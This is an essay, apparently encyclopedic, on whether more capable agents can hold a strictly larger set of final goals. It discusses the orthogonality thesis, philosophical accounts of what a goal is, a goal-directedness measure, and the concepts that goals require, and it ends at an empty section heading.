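# Whether more capable agents can hold and pursue a strictly larger set of goals

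## The claim that more capable agents have more possible goals

Some goals seem to require a minimum level of ability. A thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees. A dog can try to get a ball that has rolled under the sofa, but a thermostat can't, because nothing in it represents a ball. An adult human can want to keep a promise to a friend who has since died, which a dog presumably can't, because it has no concept of a promise. These examples might suggest a general law that as agents become more capable, they gain new possible goals and lose none. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have proposed parts of this law, usually in passing.

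A dog is more capable than a thermostat, but it may not be able to hold all of the thermostat's goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not anyone is in it. A dog will lie against a radiator for its own comfort, but as far as anyone can tell, it has never wanted to keep a room at 20 degrees, and perhaps it couldn't. If so, the dog can have a goal the thermostat can't, such as getting a ball, but lacks the thermostat's goal. One could object that a thermostat has no goals, or that "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "be warm" are the same goal. Testing the claim therefore requires first deciding what counts as a goal and when two descriptions refer to the same one.

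### Final goals, capability and goal space

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a tax return in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Nobody would normally say that a person has a drive to fill one out, but filing averts trouble that would interfere with much that the person does care about. An instrumental goal can also become a final one. Bostrom imagines an agent that needs others to trust it and therefore makes honouring its earlier commitments a final goal.

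The difference between instrumental and final goals matters here because agents gain instrumental goals almost automatically as they get better at planning. A ten-step plan has nine intermediate steps to aim at, while a one-step plan has none. Counting these would make the claim easy to establish, so the version worth arguing about concerns final goals.

Capability covers what an agent can represent, remember, infer, plan and do. An agent can be strong on one of these dimensions and weak on another, so it is safest to call B more capable than A only when B does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. By that standard a human is not more capable than a dog, because the dog has a better sense of smell, and claims about "more capable agents" don't apply to the pair. If the list of dimensions is long, hardly any two real agents are comparable, so the claim applies to very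 few pairs. Shortening the list makes the claim cover many more pairs but exposes it to counterexamples.

An agent holds a goal when it represents an outcome or condition in a way that steers its choices. It pursues the goal when it chooses and adjusts its actions over time to bring the outcome about, whether or not it succeeds. An agent's goal space is the set of goals it could hold.

### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

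The best-known position on how goals relate to ability is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures the two as axes of a graph, with every point a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is narrower than capability as defined above. He argues that nothing in the idea of great intelligence rules out a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He was arguing against the expectation that a very intelligent machine would want the sort of things people want.

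The points on the graph are possible agents subject to what Bostrom calls "weak constraints", and he gives three:

- A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, "since complex motivations would place significant demands on memory".
- For an agent really to have a set of motivations, they may need to be tied into its decision-making, which again takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.
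- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The growth claim starts from the memory constraint, but memory isn't part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it. A tape archive can store a description of any motivation and cannot plan at all. So the step from "complex motivations need memory" to "very unintelligent systems can't have them" works only if low intelligence and small memory go together, or if storing a goal is not enough for having one. The constraint is easier to defend when stated in terms of capability. Whatever else a goal requires, an agent with no room for its content can't hold it, unless something outside the agent stores that content.

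Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, immediately objected to the word "weak". In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Cannon (2012) argued that innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity, and that a constraint that excludes so many is strong. This is a fair point about numbers. But the excluded points all lie in the corner of the graph that pairs simple agents with complicated goals, and the orthogonality thesis is mainly about highly intelligent agents. Requiring a minimum level of intelligence for complex goals therefore qualifies the thesis without refuting it.

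Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He restricts it to the claim that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are "of feasible complexity" and make no intrinsic reference to the agent's intelligence. The complexity condition excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks what it wants.

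For the theoretical half of this, Armstrong relies on AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power. AIXI will pursue any goal whose attainment can be measured, if the measurement is turned into a reward signal. Because AIXI can't exist in the physical world, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like designer with the same goal, whose task is to build the best agent that could exist there. Anyone who denies that a capable agent could have that goal must then hold that even this designer must fail, and that a human society with a million years and a strong motive must fail too. In his 2012 draft, *General purpose intelligence*, posted on LessWrong, Armstrong wrote that such methods work for any utility function (a scoring of outcomes by how much the agent wants them). A reader objected that AIXI maximises a channel of sensory reward and cannot care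 about the world beyond it. Armstrong thanked him for the correction, and in the published version he refers to measurable goals.

Armstrong argues that because an agent can always be made stupider, he only has to argue that highly intelligent agents can exist with any given goal. This works if the agent keeps its goal as it becomes stupider, but it may not keep a goal like honoring the promise to the dead friend. If it loses enough memory and enough understanding of what promising is, it no longer has that goal. The argument therefore assumes that goals have no minimum requirements, which is hard to reconcile with his own proviso that goals be feasible. "Feasible" has to mean feasible for some agent, and a goal that is crippling for a dog may be no burden to a person.

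Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ties the thesis to difficulty instead of complexity. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital, he writes that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals". If aliens paid a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake need have no special trouble either. On the strong form of the thesis, wanting something as an end in itself adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get it. Some goals are impossible whatever the payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

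An agent may still be able to hold such a goal, though. Armstrong counts "construct a disproof of modus ponens" (the rule that "if p then q" and "p" together imply "q") as a legitimate goal for an intelligence, even if it is logically impossible to attain. Tractability seems to limit how effectively an agent can pursue a goal, rather than whether it can hold one. The aliens' offer is still useful for thinking about less capable agents. A dog offered any amount of meat for keeping a promise to the dead would have no way to begin. It is hard to see how an agent could aim at something without a reward if it can't do so even when offered one.

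One reader restated the claim in a comment on Armstrong's draft. If a goal is a preference order over states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any countable means of expression captures only a vanishingly small share of them. (This requires infinitely many world states. With finitely many, the number of orders is finite, though astronomically large.) Bostrom had already granted that a goal can be too complex for an agent of a given intelligence. The reader therefore argued that defenders of orthogonality are really defending an "Upscalability thesis", the claim that wherever an agent with goal G is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too. This does not imply that a less intelligent agent could also have goal G.

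*The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon 2015), a post last revised in January 2026, comes closest to stating the growth claim itself. Cannon writes that as the complexity of intelligence increases, "the possibility space of final goals expands". A simple intelligence can have only simple goals, while a complex one can have simple or complex goals. He takes the first half of this to be true by definition, which makes it hard to dispute but also rather uninformative, since it leaves open which goals are simple. His claim is also about complexity rather than capability, and a complicated machine can be useless. He stops short of the full claim, saying that a goal possible for one intelligence isn't necessarily possible for every intelligence of equal or greater complexity. He suspects, for example, that butterflies have goals no human could have.

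### Two claims inside "strictly larger"

Cannon's hesitation shows that "more possible goals" combines two claims. The threshold claim is that an agent needs a certain level of capability to hold some goals. The retention claim is that any goal possible for a less capable agent is also possible for a more capable one. Let G(A) be the goal space of the less capable agent A, and G(B) that of the more capable agent B. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three goals: warmth, food and keeping promises.

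| | G(A) | G(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold without retention | {warmth, food} | {warmth, promises} |
| Retention without threshold | {warmth, food} | {warmth, food} |
| Strict growth | {warmth, food} | {warmth, food, promises} |

In the first row, A cannot have the goal about promises, as the threshold claim requires, but B has lost the goal about food. Adding ten more sophisticated goals to B's set would make it much larger than A's, but it still would not contain all of A's goals. In the second row, B keeps all of A's goals but gains no new ones. So neither claim implies the other. The last row shows strict growth, where G(A) is a proper subset of G(B), written G(A) ⊊ G(B). This means that every goal in G(A) is also in G(B), and G(B) has at least one goal that G(A) lacks.

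Inclusion is a better way to compare the sizes of goal spaces than counting, because goal spaces may be infinite. An agent that could want any whole number of stones in its pile has a larger goal space, by inclusion, than one that could want only an even number, although the two sets of goals can be paired off one to one. Inclusion does not rank goals by worth, so a larger goal space is not necessarily a better one.

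Even if both claims are true, the set of possible goals need not grow steadily with capability. If B is slightly more capable than A and no threshold lies between them, their goal spaces may be the same. Someone who asserts a threshold has to show that no agent below it could hold the goal by any route, while someone who denies retention needs only one goal that a less capable agent could hold and a more capable one could not. Armstrong's draft describes something close to such a loss under the name "Incompleteness", the thesis that there are some goals no superintelligence of human design could have. He distinguishes it from "Convergence", the much stronger thesis that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. If a simpler agent could hold even one of the goals missing under Incompleteness, retention would fail for machines that people could build.

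These writers make different claims. Bostrom tentatively makes a threshold claim, that some goals require a minimum amount of memory. The Upscalability thesis is a retention claim, that agents can keep their goals as they become more capable, and its author grants the threshold claim as trivial. Armstrong defends retention for the most capable agents but is ambiguous about the least capable. Cannon asserts thresholds and doubts retention, though his word "expands" suggests both.

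### Whose goals are in the set

G(B) is also ambiguous. It could be the set of goals that some possible agent as capable as B could hold, the set that B itself could come to have given its make-up and history, or, more loosely, the set that B has now. Each of these sets contains the next, but we can infer little about the others from growth in one.

Nearly all the theses above concern levels of capability, not individual agents. Arbital explicitly describes orthogonality as a claim about the whole space of designs, that at least one possible agent has the goal in question. It gives AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, as an example of a design that can't have every goal the space allows. AIXI-tl can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and making it want large diamonds in the outside world would take a major redesign.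 An agent of that type could therefore be far better at planning than any human and still be unable to want diamonds, while other agents at its level want them without difficulty. The Upscalability thesis likewise implies that a smarter agent with the old goal is possible, but not that a given agent could still have that goal after being made smarter.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes readers for conflating two claims. According to the post, the usual arguments support only a very weak thesis, that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. But many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a claim about which goals agents will tend to have.

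The goals an agent can acquire depend on how it learns as well as on how capable it is. A LessWrong discussion, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, includes an example from the video game Minecraft. Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding behaviour so that it becomes more frequent. Rewarding them only for beating the game fails in practice. Rewarding them for exploring and gathering new resources works much better, and makes them more likely to win even though winning itself isn't rewarded. "Beat the game" is a short, simple goal well within the range of agents at that level, yet rewarding only winning doesn't train them to achieve it.

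The set of goals an agent has at a given moment can shrink while its capability grows. Bostrom describes how this could happen to a machine that stores its values in an explicit utility function. If storing or processing part of the function uses more resources than that part is ever likely to yield, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. Similarly, a person who has given up every ambition except gardening wants very little, but could still come to want almost anything that other people want.

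## What it takes to have a goal

A dog can lack one of a thermostat's goals only if thermostats have goals, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. The answer affects how capable something must be to have a goal. If holding some quantity near a fixed value is enough, then a strip of metal and a switch can have one. If an agent must also be able to keep an outcome in mind while it has no idea how to bring it about, many animals may not qualify.

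Goals might be patterns in behaviour, feedback loops, inner states that represent outcomes, or whatever a creature tries to get. Good test cases for these four accounts include a thermostat, a chess program, natural selection and the digger wasp. Natural selection has produced eyes and hearts, although nothing in the process represents seeing or pumping. The digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there, and goes in to inspect before pulling it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and in the usual telling she will do this dozens of times. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that gave up the routine after a few rounds, so it is safer to treat the endlessly repeating wasp as an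 idealised case.

### Patterns in behaviour

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. A player could work from the machine's physical state or from its program, but a good chess computer is too complicated for either. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to ask which move would be best for something that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that anything really has beliefs and desires if this strategy lets us make many reliable predictions about its behaviour.

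One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything, even a lectern, which stays where it is just as it would if it wanted to. Dennett replies that nobody learns anything about the lectern this way, because everyone already knew that it would stay put. He also considers a case from Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict all human behaviour from physics alone, and asks whether people would then have no beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view. Dennett says that the Martians would be missing something real. They would miss, for example, that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, and that the market will respond in the same way to all of them. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

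Dennett grants a thermostat a handful of beliefs and even fewer desires. But the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So it has no concept of heat, and at most it "wants" some unspecified thing to have more of some unspecified property. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and letting it choose the fuel and buy from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could be doing, until in practice only one interpretation fits, though there is "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world.

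If Dennett is right, the plain thermostat had a goal so unspecific that it would suit a water tank equally well, not the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. The thermostat would then be a weaker counterexample to the retention claim than it first appeared.

Even if having a goal is a matter of degree, some goals may be out of reach for some agents. Dennett's example is a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. It is hard to see what a creature without language could do to single out that meal. He also thinks that language can make desires look more exact than they were. A customer who asks for baked beans and hears "How many?" has to name a number, although the original desire didn't include one. Some of the extra goals that speakers seem to have may come from this pressure to be precise.

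Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and nothing else. Calling them food-seeking therefore captures something that physiology leaves out. The same simple mechanism explains every switch a thermostat makes, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. On this test, having a goal requires several different routes to the same end, which the idealised wasp probably lacks.

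### Feedback loops

On the control account, which comes from engineering, a system has a goal if it has a set point, measures the actual value, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat is therefore a perfect example of a system with a goal, rather than a marginal one.

On this account, a system can have a goal about a quantity only if it can sense and affect that quantity. These thresholds are easy to check but have little to do with intelligence. Fitting the thermostat's controller with a float and a valve gives it a goal about water levels without making it more intelligent. A chess program has no obvious set point, since it compares moves and picks the one with the highest score. If an account applies more readily to a float and valve than to a chess program, it probably describes one way of pursuing goals, not what all goals have in common.

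### States that stand for an outcome

Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list to distinguish two kinds of representation. If a shopping list doesn't match the groceries in the bag, the mistake is in the groceries, whereas if an inventory of what someone has bought doesn't match them, the mistake is in the inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive, and she counts desires as directive. A desire has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it towards producing what it represents.

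For Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind kept being reproduced. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. The eyeblink reflex, for example, may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps dirt out of an eye. So a desire can have the function of bringing about its own fulfilment even if, like the desire to square the circle, it can never be fulfilled.

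Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct pushmi-pullyu representations. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call indicates that food is there and also brings the chicks. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to the action, without the chick forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion. The honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there, is probably another example.

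This suggests a threshold for having goals. A representation that only directs is useless to an animal that can't combine it with separate representations of the facts, which takes practical inference (reasoning from a goal and some facts to an action). An animal with only pushmi-pullyu states can respond to available food, but it can't want food while having no idea how to get it.

Marc Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are pushmi-pullyu representations. If so, purely directive states can't distinguish more sophisticated animals from simpler ones. The threshold may still hold, because it concerns an animal's ability to combine a stored goal with facts it learned separately. Experimenters can investigate that ability without settling what gives representations their content.

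*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) also treats describing and valuing as parts of one thing. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't. By this definition, an agent can't have a goal that depends on a difference it could never experience, so it couldn't prefer real diamonds to perfect fakes.

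Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that agents don't need to represent their goals. They cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode how far they have got through a task, and infer that a mouse needn't represent the goal explicitly. But progress has to be progress towards something, so the mice may represent the goal in an unexpected format. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that systems don't encode goals directly. However, this is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points and never chose an action.

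### Trying to get

Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. She meant this only for creatures with sensation, so it does not apply to thermostats or chess programs, however persistently they operate.

A dog whose ball has rolled under the sofa pushes its nose in, then a paw, and then goes round the back. These changes of method make it clear that the dog is after the ball. It is much harder to think of anything a dog could do that would count as trying to keep a promise to a dead friend. It might wait by the grave, but it would do that if it simply missed him. People sometimes want things they don't try to get, such as rain tomorrow. Anscombe's remark allows for this because it treats trying as a primitive sign of wanting rather than a definition of it, so a lack of trying doesn't prove a lack of wanting.

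### The four cases compared

| | Pattern in behaviour | Feedback loop | State that stands for an outcome | Trying to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but a very unspecific goal | Yes | Barely | No |
| Digger wasp | Yes, but a narrow goal | In part | Perhaps a pushmi-pullyu state | Yes, for the cricket |
| Chess program | Yes | Only by stretching the term | Yes | No, for lack of sensation |
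| Natural selection | Only over short distances | No | No | No |

On an ordinary day, it is easy to predict the wasp by supposing that she wants a burrow stocked with food for her young. The experiment breaks that prediction, because an agent that wanted a stocked burrow would eventually skip the inspection. A narrower goal, such as having the cricket at the entrance before going in, predicts what she does much better. So her repetition is better evidence that her goal is smaller than it looked than that she has none. Feeding the young explains why the routine exists, but it may not be anything she wants. (The same doubt arises about animals that store food for a winter they have never seen.)

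Natural selection is harder to fit in. It probably has no goals of its own, because it can't accept a worse design now for the sake of a better one later, as almost any planner could. Someone who treated it as an agent that wants well-designed animals would still often predict correctly which traits will spread. Dennett imagines visitors to a distant planet who work out what its inhabitants want by assuming that selection has fitted them to their surroundings, but the goals in that story belong to the inhabitants. Selection has produced creatures with an enormous range of goals, so what a process brings about is a poor guide to what it aims at.

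### A stored goal that steers nothing

Bostrom suggests that motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with an agent's decision processes. Dennett's early paper has a helpful parallel. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information only in a very weak sense. An agent is in much the same position if no other part of it can read its utility function. For the function to guide the agent's choices, it has to receive predicted outcomes in a form it can process, and the scores it returns have to affect what the agent does.

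A system can meet only some of these conditions. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of program: those that can't interpret themselves as having goals, those that can but don't change their behaviour as a result, and those that also adjust their behaviour to reach those goals. A scale described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) similarly gives a low rating to systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect.

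Armstrong assumes that an agent can keep its goal however stupid someone makes it. An agent's utility function might score futures by how many promises people keep in them. If damage shortens the agent's plans from ten steps to one, it can still have this goal, and it will keep the promises that take one step to keep. But if the damage spreads until the agent can't tell a promise from any other remark, it can no longer evaluate its utility function, even though the function is still in memory, unchanged. It is then unclear whether the agent still has the goal, as Armstrong's assumption requires.

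On the control account, an agent no longer has a goal once the control loop is broken. Dennett's test is whether the goal still helps to predict what the agent does, and by then it doesn't. In the stages between having the goal and losing it, there may be no answer about whether the agent has it. Dennett compares people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs, or to deceive themselves, to a partly melted amplifier, for which no wiring diagram is quite right any more. He thinks there is no fact of the matter about exactly what such people believe or want.

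Millikan's account is more favourable to Armstrong. Since functions come from history, a state can keep its function when the machinery around it fails, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping. The stored utility function might therefore still be a directive representation of kept promises. But a physically identical agent that arose by accident would have no such history and no such goal. At most, this account lets agents that used to be more capable keep their goals. An agent that had always been less capable would need some other history to give its state that function.

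The damaged agent also makes no attempt to keep promises. A sleeping person doesn't either, and still wants to keep them. But the sleeper has all the necessary abilities and will use them on waking, whereas the agent would need to regain one. If the possibility of repair were enough for having a goal, a dog would already want promises kept if surgery could give it the concept of a promise.

The damaged agent doesn't hold the stored goal, because that goal no longer guides its choices. Armstrong's assumption is safe when the damage affects planning or speed, but fails when it affects what the agent needs to evaluate the goal. Armstrong himself suggests adding bugs to an agent to generate new goals, though this makes the agent somewhat less intelligent. If the damaged agent now gives high scores to any future in which people often say "I promise", it could be evaluating the old goal badly or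 a new one well, and its behaviour may not show which.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random. The calculation has three steps:

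1. Choose a decision D and a utility function U over outcomes that the decision may affect.
2. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, find the most random policy (rule for choosing actions) that reaches it. This gives a family of predictions that covers every level of competence.
3. Find the policy in the family that best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the score of a random guess.

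For a single decision with n options, this comes to

MEG_U(π) = max_p E_π[log p(D | s) − log(1/n)],

where π is the system's actual policy, s is what it observes, and p ranges over the family of predictions.

If a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour just as well, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between boiler on and boiler off would also get 0.69 for each decision. Under this measure, a goal is any utility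 function that helps to predict behaviour, whether or not anything in the system represents it.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The measure therefore depends on both how much the agent wants the goal and how able it is to reach it, so a clumsy agent that wants the corner above all else could get the same low score as a skilful one that hardly cares. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. But the score stayed high when they searched over many possible utility functions, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

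The score also depends on which variables one chooses. Any system with fixed responses scores as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and every system gets zero for outcomes it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. A threshold in MEG would therefore show how capable an agent must be to be effective at something, but the agent may need much less capability to want it.

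### Thresholds and descriptions

If goals are feedback loops or inner representations, the threshold for having one is a fact about how an agent works, such as whether it has a sensor for some quantity or can combine a stored goal with new facts. Anscombe's test is almost as definite for goals that call for distinctive behaviour. For Dennett, the threshold is the point where attributing a goal starts to improve predictions. This point isn't arbitrary, since supposing that a dog cares about promises doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. But exactly where it falls depends on how much improvement one asks for and what other descriptions are available.

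Some writers in this tradition go further. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that the same system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and doubts that testing whether behaviour is optimal for some task can, in principle, separate agents from non-agents. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on Dennett, recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

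Even those who think goals are inner representations have to decide how finely to divide them. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in less than a certain number of minutes. An agent with no grasp of duration can have only the first goal. Whether a player who learns to tell the time gains a new goal or a more detailed version of the old one is partly a matter of description, and so is any count of the player's goals. But however its goals are described, an agent with no grasp of duration lacks the ability to tell a quick win from a slow one. The threshold claim is strongest when it concerns abilities like this, which an agent needs if the difference between two outcomes is to affect its choice.

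## Goals that require abstract concepts

A dog can tell its owner's voice from a stranger's, but it has no apparent way to tell a kept promise from a broken one. The usual argument for the threshold claim generalises from cases like this:

1. To want something to be so, an agent must be able to think of it.
2. To think of it, the agent must have the concepts that make up the thought.
3. Some concepts require abilities that some agents lack.
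4. So some goals are closed to those agents.

The conclusion follows if at least one concept in step 3 is part of a goal somebody could have. But each premise has apparent counterexamples, most involving animals or small children.

### Wanting and knowing

The first premise goes back at least 1,600 years, to Augustine's *On the Trinity*, which holds that nobody can love a thing he is wholly ignorant of. Augustine argues that students are no exception, because they always know something about what they want to learn. Someone who takes up rhetoric already knows that it is the science of speaking. A man who can't read, but has seen a letter carry words to somebody far away, knows what he wants to be able to do.

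Augustine's best example is a person who hears *temetum*, an obsolete Latin word for wine, and wants to know what it means. The hearer can't love the meaning, because he doesn't know it. According to Augustine, he loves understanding what people say, and he knows what that is. But he also needs the concept of a sign. Augustine points out that someone who took *temetum* for a mere sound would look no further, because he would already have heard all of it. A dog presumably hears most of what people say as mere sound, so it can't want to find out what a word means.

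Augustine thinks a person can want a thing he knows only by its general kind or from other people's praise. The person pictures it using things he has already come across. If the real thing turns out to be different from what he pictured, then on Augustine's view he didn't love the real thing until he met it.

Scholastic philosophers expressed the premise as the maxim *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum* (nothing is willed unless it is first known). They also distinguished sensory appetite, which pursues concrete things that the senses present as good, from the will, which responds to goods that the mind grasps in the abstract. So a dog that smells meat knows enough to want it, even without a concept of meat. The maxim supports the first premise for every goal, but it supports the second only for goals that an agent can't perceive with its senses.

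### Wanting to go on existing

In *Abortion and Infanticide*, the philosopher Michael Tooley (1972) wrote that "the desires a thing can have are limited by the concepts it possesses". He argued that the most basic way to describe a desire is as a desire that a certain proposition be true, so having a desire requires understanding the proposition, and therefore having the concepts it involves.

Tooley then asked what it takes to want to go on existing. He argued that this is a desire for a subject of experiences that exists now to continue to exist, and not just for a living body to survive. If some future technology reprogrammed a person's brain, replacing all of his memories, beliefs and character traits, Tooley thinks it would destroy that person, although no organism would die. To have the desire, a creature needs the concept of a continuing subject and must believe that it is one itself.

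A mouse that runs from a cat may want the cat further away, or want to be back in its hole. Getting what it wants will keep it alive, but it need not want to be alive. Tooley makes a similar point about a newborn kitten in pain. The kitten can want the pain to stop without having a concept of itself, because it wants the absence of a certain sensation, and one can describe that without mentioning a self.

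Tooley combined this claim with a view about how rights depend on desires, and concluded that newborn babies have no serious right to life and that some adult animals may have one. Someone who finds that conclusion abhorrent can reject the view about rights and still accept the claim about desires.

Tooley's requirement that a creature believe itself to be a continuing subject is harder to defend than his requirement that it have the concept of one. A philosopher who becomes convinced that continuing selves don't exist will still look both ways before crossing the road, and will probably still say that he wants to be alive next year. Tooley would have to say that the philosopher is wrong about what he wants, or that he hasn't given up the belief. But the philosopher still has the concept of a continuing self, since he needs it to deny that such selves exist.

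### Hunger and thirst

Tooley treats "I want an apple" as shorthand for something like "I want it to be the case that I eat an apple soon". This is plausible for an adult, but a hungry newborn lamb pushes at its mother's underside until it finds a teat, sucks, and settles down, presumably without having thought about milk beforehand. If the lamb wanted milk, then premise 1 is false as it stands.

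The hungry lamb wants food, not just an end to the feeling of hunger, so its case differs from the kitten's. A drug that numbed its hunger would remove the want without satisfying it. Bertrand Russell proposed in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that a creature desires, roughly, whatever ends its restlessness. Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's view would imply that he had wanted the punch.

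It seems better to accept that the lamb wants milk, and to explain why milk is what it wants by how lambs are built. A shortage of nourishment starts the search, milk ends it, and the mechanism exists because it helped earlier lambs get milk. On Millikan's account, that history would be enough to give the state its function. A sheep can crave salt in the same way without any idea of what salt is.

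Dogs have no such mechanism for promises. Nothing in a dog's body runs low when somebody breaks a promise, and it can't taste or smell that somebody has kept one. Hunger and thirst are therefore an exception to premise 1, but only for goals that an agent's body or senses already pick out. Something in the agent's thinking has to pick out any other goal.

### Thought without language

The philosopher Donald Davidson took premise 2 much further than Tooley did. *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up the wrong tree. Davidson doubts that the dog can think the cat went up that oak, though it is natural to say so, because thinking of anything as a tree would take many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He then argues that a creature can't have any beliefs without the concept of belief, because it has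 to grasp that it might be mistaken. He also argues that only creatures with language can have this concept. Since he thinks that desires and other attitudes depend on beliefs, on his view a dog can't have any of them.

If Davidson is right, there is a single large threshold, language, and agents without it have no goals. Humans would then have a strictly larger set of goals than dogs, but only trivially, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Dogs would have no simple goals for a more capable agent to keep or lose.

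Few people who work on animal minds accept this. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things and that Davidson's argument fails on each meaning. If it means a full understanding of what beliefs are, it may well require language, but children have beliefs before they have that understanding. If it means only the ability to distinguish how things look from how they are, many animals without language have it. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Roskies's argument removes a reason for thinking that animals can't have thoughts, though, as she recognises, it doesn't prove that they do.

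Babies provide more direct evidence. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) describes experiments in which babies who can't yet talk keep track of the crackers in two buckets, compare the amounts, and use the comparison to choose which bucket to crawl to. Carey takes this to show that they already have some concepts. Since they do all this to reach the crackers, they presumably also want them.

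José Luis Bermúdez defends a position between Davidson's and the view that animals think much as people do. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that creatures without language can think about the things around them but can't think about thoughts, which would put some goals about minds out of their reach. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Hans-Johann Glock also allows that animals can have simple thoughts. He is unconvinced by Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but thinks Davidson's other arguments, including the one about how thoughts depend on each other, help show how far thought needs language.

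Even if the dog barking at the oak lacks the concept of a tree, it may have a cruder one, such as a tall thing that cats disappear up. That is enough to explain the barking and for the dog to want to get to the top. It is hard to find a cruder version of the concept of a promise. Without the idea that one creature can tell another it will do something and later be bound by that, there is nothing about a promise for the dog to care about. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for promises even if Davidson is wrong about dogs and trees.

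### Partial concepts

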